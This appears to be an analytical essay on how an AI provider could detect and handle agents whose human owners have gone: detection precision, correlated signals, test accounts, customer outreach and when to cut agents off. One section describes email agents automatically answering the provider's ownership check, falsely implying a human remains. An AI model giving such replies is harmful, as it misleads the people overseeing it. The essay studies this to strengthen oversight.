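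One of Anthropic's examples is a weekly job that looks for outdated software documentation. The agent drafts corrections and submits them for an editor to review. Because the editor reviews them on GitHub, the provider sees the same prompt every week and no reply from anyone. Anthropic intended its product to be used this way, so a provider that treated the pattern as suspicious would be flagging legitimate use.

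### One test and a million keys

As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider has 1,000,000 active keys, each used by one agent. Of these, 1,000 belong to ownerless agents, 300,000 to unattended pipelines with owners, and 699,000 to agents with a human in the loop. The provider uses timing, repetition and the lack of human messages to flag agents that seem to run without a human.

| Condition | Keys | Share flagged | Keys flagged |
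|---|---|---|---|
| Ownerless | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Unattended, with an owner | 300,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| Human in the loop | 699,000 | 0.5% | 3,495 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 34,395 |

The precision of a test is the share of its flags that are correct:

precision = ownerless keys flagged ÷ all keys flagged = 900 ÷ 34,395 = 2.6%

About 37 of every 38 flags from this test are wrong, even though it finds nine in ten ownerless agents and is about 27 times as likely to flag an ownerless agent as one with an owner. This is because agents with owners outnumber ownerless ones by 999 to 1. A real test would probably do worse. Several of the signs used to detect missing people are normal in a pipeline, so it might flag far more than 10 per cent of the 300,000.

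Suppose that unattended pipelines double to 600,000 as customers automate more of their work, leaving 399,000 agents with a human in the loop. The test now flags 60,000 pipelines, 1,995 agents with a human in the loop and the same 900 ownerless agents. Precision falls to 1.4 per cent, although neither the test nor the number of ownerless agents has changed.

The 100 ownerless agents that the test misses would include some of the most worrying ones. The furniture shop's bot answers people all day, so a test based on the absence of human messages would miss it.

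### Adding a test for neglect

The provider can narrow down the 34,395 flagged keys by checking them for signs of neglect, such as a creator who has left the organisation, a long gap since anyone signed in, or continued requests to a model that the provider has retired. Suppose 80 per cent of the flagged ownerless keys show enough of these signs, along with 2 per cent of the flagged unattended keys and 1 per cent of those with a human in the loop. That leaves 720 ownerless keys, 600 unattended ones and 35 with a human in the loop. Of these 1,355 keys, 53 per cent are ownerless, so the provider might reasonably write to customers about all of them.

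That figure depends on how common ownerless agents are, which nobody knows. If only 100 of the million keys belonged to ownerless agents, the same two tests would have a precision of 10 per cent. With 10,000, precision would be 92 per cent. A provider could therefore know how often the tests flag each kind of account and still be unable to say whether most of its flags were right.

The result also depends on the assumption that 2 per cent of the flagged unattended keys look neglected. If 20 per cent did, the provider would be left with 6,000 working pipelines and the same 720 ownerless agents, and precision would drop to 11 per cent.

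| Unattended pipelines | Traffic test only | Both tests, 2% of flagged pipelines look neglected | Both tests, 20% look neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 2.6% | 53% | 11% |
| 600,000 | 1.4% | 37% | 6% |

The higher figure is quite plausible because the first test flags the most regular and least supervised pipelines, whose owners have the least reason to visit the account.

Good engineering can make a supervised pipeline look unattended. Claude Code's bare mode, which Anthropic recommends for scripts, gives the same result on every machine because it ignores local configuration. Scripts can also request a cost figure with each reply, so the owner can follow spending without opening the usage dashboard. An engineer who used both features might check her pipeline's results and costs every day, but the provider would see very steady traffic and an account that nobody seemed to visit.

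### Why the strengths can't simply be multiplied

A provider can combine tests with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. At the start, the odds that a key is ownerless are 1 to 999. Each test multiplies the odds by its strength, meaning how many times as likely an ownerless agent is to show the sign as an owned one:

odds after both tests = odds before × strength of the first × strength of the second *among keys that the first has flagged*

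The last part of the formula is easy to overlook. In the example, the traffic test has a strength of about 27. If 2 per cent of the flagged pipelines look neglected, the neglect test has a strength of about 42 among flagged keys, and the odds after both tests are slightly better than even. If 20 per cent look neglected, its strength falls to 4.4 and the odds fall to about 1 to 8.

A provider that evaluated the two tests separately might never notice how much their results overlap. Suppose the neglect test flagged 6,000 of all 300,000 unattended pipelines, or 2 per cent. If neglect were unrelated to steady traffic, about 600 of those would be among the 30,000 pipelines that the traffic test flags. But all 6,000 could be among the 30,000, making up 20 per cent of them. Each test's separate results would be the same in both cases, but the precision of the two tests combined could be 53 per cent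 in the first case and 11 per cent in the second.

Treating related signs as independent overstates the evidence, and the error grows with every sign the provider adds. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is ownerless, and four signs each seem ten times as common among ownerless agents as among others: an unchanging prompt, a fixed schedule, no interactive sessions and an old key. If the provider multiplies them, it gets a combined strength of 10,000 and a probability of about 91 per cent that an agent with all four signs is ownerless. But if all four merely show that somebody built a working program and left it alone, the last three add almost nothing to the first. The combined strength is then close to 10, and the probability is about 1 per cent.

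It therefore helps to choose signs with different causes. An owner who ignores a pipeline because it works has a reason to act when it breaks, so when an agent keeps a steady schedule, an unrepaired failure is stronger added evidence that no one remains than an old key is. The failure has to stop the agent from doing its job, since unsatisfactory results are common, and in the November sample Claude judged only 49 per cent of the API tasks to have succeeded. Even an unrepaired failure isn't fully independent of the other signs, because an owner who rarely looks at a pipeline will also be slow to notice that it has broken.

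Keys can also be related. If a retailer sets up the same agent for each of its 500 shops, each with its own key, and the provider misjudges one agent, it will probably misjudge all 500. Those flags would come from a single mistake, so the provider would do better to count them as one case and send the retailer one message.

### No confirmed cases to learn from

To measure how the tests overlap, a provider needs examples of agents known to be ownerless, and nobody appears to have published any. The trace that Nixon and colleagues released gives the time, model, token counts and an anonymous user ID for each request, but not who, if anyone, was responsible for it. The researchers suggest that users who send many requests to many models may be automated applications, proxies or agents. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know who the users are.

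Anthropic had trouble finding suitable examples even for simpler judgments, such as whether a task had succeeded. For its January report, it compared Claude's classifications of chats with a researcher's, using a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. It used internal and synthetic data for API traffic. It acknowledged that neither fully represented real use and concluded only that its measures pointed in the right direction.

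A researcher's judgment would not help much in determining ownership either. Someone who reads a conversation can often tell whether Claude did what the user wanted, but the sales report reads the same before and after the analyst leaves, so the correct answer has to come from outside the traffic.

Anthropic also found that, for judging success, a simple classifier agreed with human ratings better than a complex one. A provider with only a few confirmed ownerless agents would have another reason to prefer simple rules, because a complex model could learn incidental details of those cases, such as the harness they used, and treat them as signs that an agent has no owner.

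### Abandoning accounts on purpose

A provider could create its own examples. Its staff might open 100 accounts, set up an ordinary agent on each, look after them for several months and then stop, leaving messages, failed payments and retirement notices unanswered. The team that runs the detection tests would not know which accounts were involved. The provider would then measure how many of the accounts its tests flagged and how long that took.

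Strictly speaking, these agents would still have owners, since the staff would know about them and could switch them off. That hardly matters if the staff do nothing, because the provider's records would look the same as if the agents had no owners. The agents should write only to mailboxes and databases that the provider controls, so that the experiment doesn't bother anyone.

This method measures only the share of ownerless agents that the tests catch. If the tests flagged 90 of the 100 accounts, the true detection rate for agents of this kind would probably be between 83 and 94 per cent. The provider still wouldn't know how many working pipelines it would flag by mistake, or how common ownerless agents are among its real customers.

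The accounts would also reflect how the staff imagined an abandoned agent. A team that thinks first of nightly reports may build 80 accounts for those and none for a furniture shop. Real accounts lose their owners in messier ways, such as when a colleague partly takes over the work or a finance department keeps replacing the card for years. Some of these processes can't be sped up, so a six-month experiment won't show what a three-year-old account looks like.

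At little expense, the provider could also set up a second group of agents whose owners behave like busy people, checking the results once a month, ignoring routine emails and fixing only serious problems. If the tests flagged most of these agents too, the provider would know that the tests were detecting inattention.

### Asking a random sample of customers

The provider could also pick keys at random and ask the customers whether anyone is responsible for the agents using those keys. This would cover the full variety of real accounts and, if everyone answered, show how common ownerless agents are. But a simple random sample would be very inefficient. If one key in 1,000 is used by ownerless agents, a sample of 1,000 keys has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them.

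Sampling flagged and unflagged keys separately would be more practical. In the example, following up 300 of the 1,355 keys that failed both tests would give the precision to within about six percentage points, easily enough to distinguish 53 per cent from 11 per cent. Finding out what the tests miss would be much harder, because ownerless agents use only 280 of the other 998,645 keys, or about one in 3,600, so a sample of 1,000 would probably include none.

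The largest problem is that the provider most wants to know about the customers who don't answer. If 180 of the 300 customers reply and 170 of them recognise their agents, the share with owners could be anywhere from 57 to 97 per cent, depending on the 120 who didn't reply. The provider would have to pursue those cases by phone, through a company register or through other people on the account, which is slow but possible for 120 cases.

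Asking whether anyone owns an agent's work can also lead someone to take ownership of it. Suppose a manager at the retailer receives the message, finds the sales report and decides to keep it. The report had no owner until then, so the provider should count this case as a correct flag. To identify such cases, the provider should ask whether anyone knew about the agent before the message arrived, although some people will falsely say they did to avoid embarrassment.

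The provider would have to repeat the measurement as its customers change. A precision measured when there were 300,000 pipelines would be badly out of date once there were 600,000. The time of year may matter too. In the June report, Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. An agent built for tax season could look abandoned by August even though its owner expects to need it again in spring.

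### What a reply proves

Even with both tests, the provider would have only a list of agents that may be ownerless. To confirm that an agent is ownerless, somebody has to try to reach its owner. The value of any reply as evidence depends on what the person or software replying had to know and do.

| Response | What it shows | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A server accepts the message | The address works | Any server left running |
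| "Yes, we still use this account" | Someone answers the account's email | An administrator who has never heard of the agent, or software that handles email |
| Someone signs in and confirms that particular key | Someone with access to the account approved it | An administrator who approves a long list without checking |
| Someone explains what the agent does and pauses it at an agreed time | Someone knows about the agent and can stop it | Very little, apart from another agent with control of the schedule |

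Only the last response covers both parts of the definition of an owner. The provider could check it without reading any messages, by seeing whether requests stop at the agreed time and then resume. But many customers would object to pausing a working system to satisfy a supplier. For most accounts, a reply from a named person who can say what the agent is for should be enough.

A reply can also reveal a different problem with the account. If the customer answers promptly that it has no such agent, someone may have stolen the key, or a colleague may have set up the agent without telling anyone.

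### Why an agent might answer

An agent that can read and send email might reply to the provider on its own. Suppose the retailer's account is registered to a shared mailbox, where an agent answers routine messages from suppliers. When the provider asks whether the account is still in use, the agent finds a sales report from that morning in the mailbox and replies that it is. The agent has followed its instructions and hasn't tried to deceive anyone.

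If the furniture shop's former director registered the API account with the shop's support address, the provider's message would go to the bot. The bot would thank the provider for getting in touch and promise that a colleague would reply soon, even if nobody was left to do so.

When one program sends notices to another, an acknowledgment is even weaker evidence that a human remains. OpenAI can send project safety alerts and warnings about particular users to a web address that the customer controls. This is useful when a security team has connected the address to its own alarms, but the program at that address will normally acknowledge each message automatically for as long as the server runs.

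The provider can reduce the risk by using a channel the agent probably doesn't have. It could phone, write to the company's registered office or ask for a sign-in that requires a physical security key. None of these is completely safe, since software can answer phones, but an email agent is unlikely to control all of them. The provider should also ask a question that can't be answered from the contents of the mailbox, such as who would be affected if the agent stopped.

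### Why silence is weak evidence

There are many reasons an owner might not reply. The message may have landed in a spam folder or gone to the wrong person. An unexpected email asking someone to sign in and confirm an API key looks like phishing, and a careful employee might delete it. People also receive more automated messages than they can read. If Anthropic's staff can't keep up with the output of their own agents, customers may well overlook a routine question from a supplier.

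In the example, an unanswered message adds little evidence that an agent is ownerless. Suppose that 95 per cent of messages about ownerless agents are still unanswered after a month, along with 40 per cent of those about agents with owners. Of the 1,355 keys that failed both tests, 684 ownerless and 254 owned ones would remain, raising the probability that an agent is ownerless from 53 to 73 per cent. If the signals are correlated as before, the probability rises from 11 to 22 per cent, and the provider is left with 684 ownerless agents and more than 2,400 with owners.

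A second unanswered email to the same address would add much less evidence than the first, because whatever stopped the owner from seeing one would probably stop the other. Several unanswered attempts through different channels, to different people, over a few months would be considerably stronger evidence.

### Cutting off an agent or waiting

At some point the provider has to decide what to do about an agent whose owner hasn't answered. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is ownerless, *W* the harm of cutting off an agent that has an owner, and *D* the harm that an ownerless agent would do if the provider waited another month. Cutting it off does less expected harm when:

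*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

Suppose the sales report costs $10 a month to run, and stopping it would waste $500 of somebody's time if it has an owner. The provider should then be 98 per cent sure that the report is ownerless before stopping it, and neither the tests nor a month of silence can justify that much confidence. Now take an agent that emails customers price quotes from an outdated list. If a month of wrong quotes would cost those customers $5,000, and a mistaken cut-off would cost $1,000, the provider needs to be only 17 per cent sure.

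A provider could be equally suspicious of an agent that writes reports and one that quotes prices, but the right decision would differ because the agents do different things. A provider that may not read the messages might know that an agent runs at 2 a.m. but not which of these jobs it does. It could ask customers to state each API key's purpose when they create it, but the description could be out of date by the time the provider needs it.

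Some agents are dangerous both to stop and to leave running. An agent that monitors a trader's positions may be the only thing that warns of a loss, so mistakenly cutting it off during market hours could be very expensive. If the trader has died, the same agent might keep recommending investments to people who think someone is checking the recommendations.

The formula also doesn't account for who is harmed. A mistaken cut-off harms one of the provider's customers, who will complain and may leave. An ownerless agent usually harms other people, such as the customers who received the wrong quotes, and they may not know which company runs the model. The provider also earns a little money from each request, so if it considered only its own interests, it would probably wait too long to cut off an ownerless agent.

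A short, announced pause would do much less damage than a permanent cut-off. System administrators sometimes use a scream test, in which they disconnect an unclaimed machine and see who complains. A provider could refuse an agent's requests for one working day, return an error that explains why, and restore access once somebody responded. If the analyst's replacement read the report every morning, he would notice that morning. The owner of an annual report might not notice for months, so silence after a pause would still leave some doubt.

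Customers could mark the agents that a provider must never pause, such as the one that monitors the trader's positions. Those exemptions should expire unless somebody renews them. Otherwise an exemption would still protect the agent after the person who requested it had gone.
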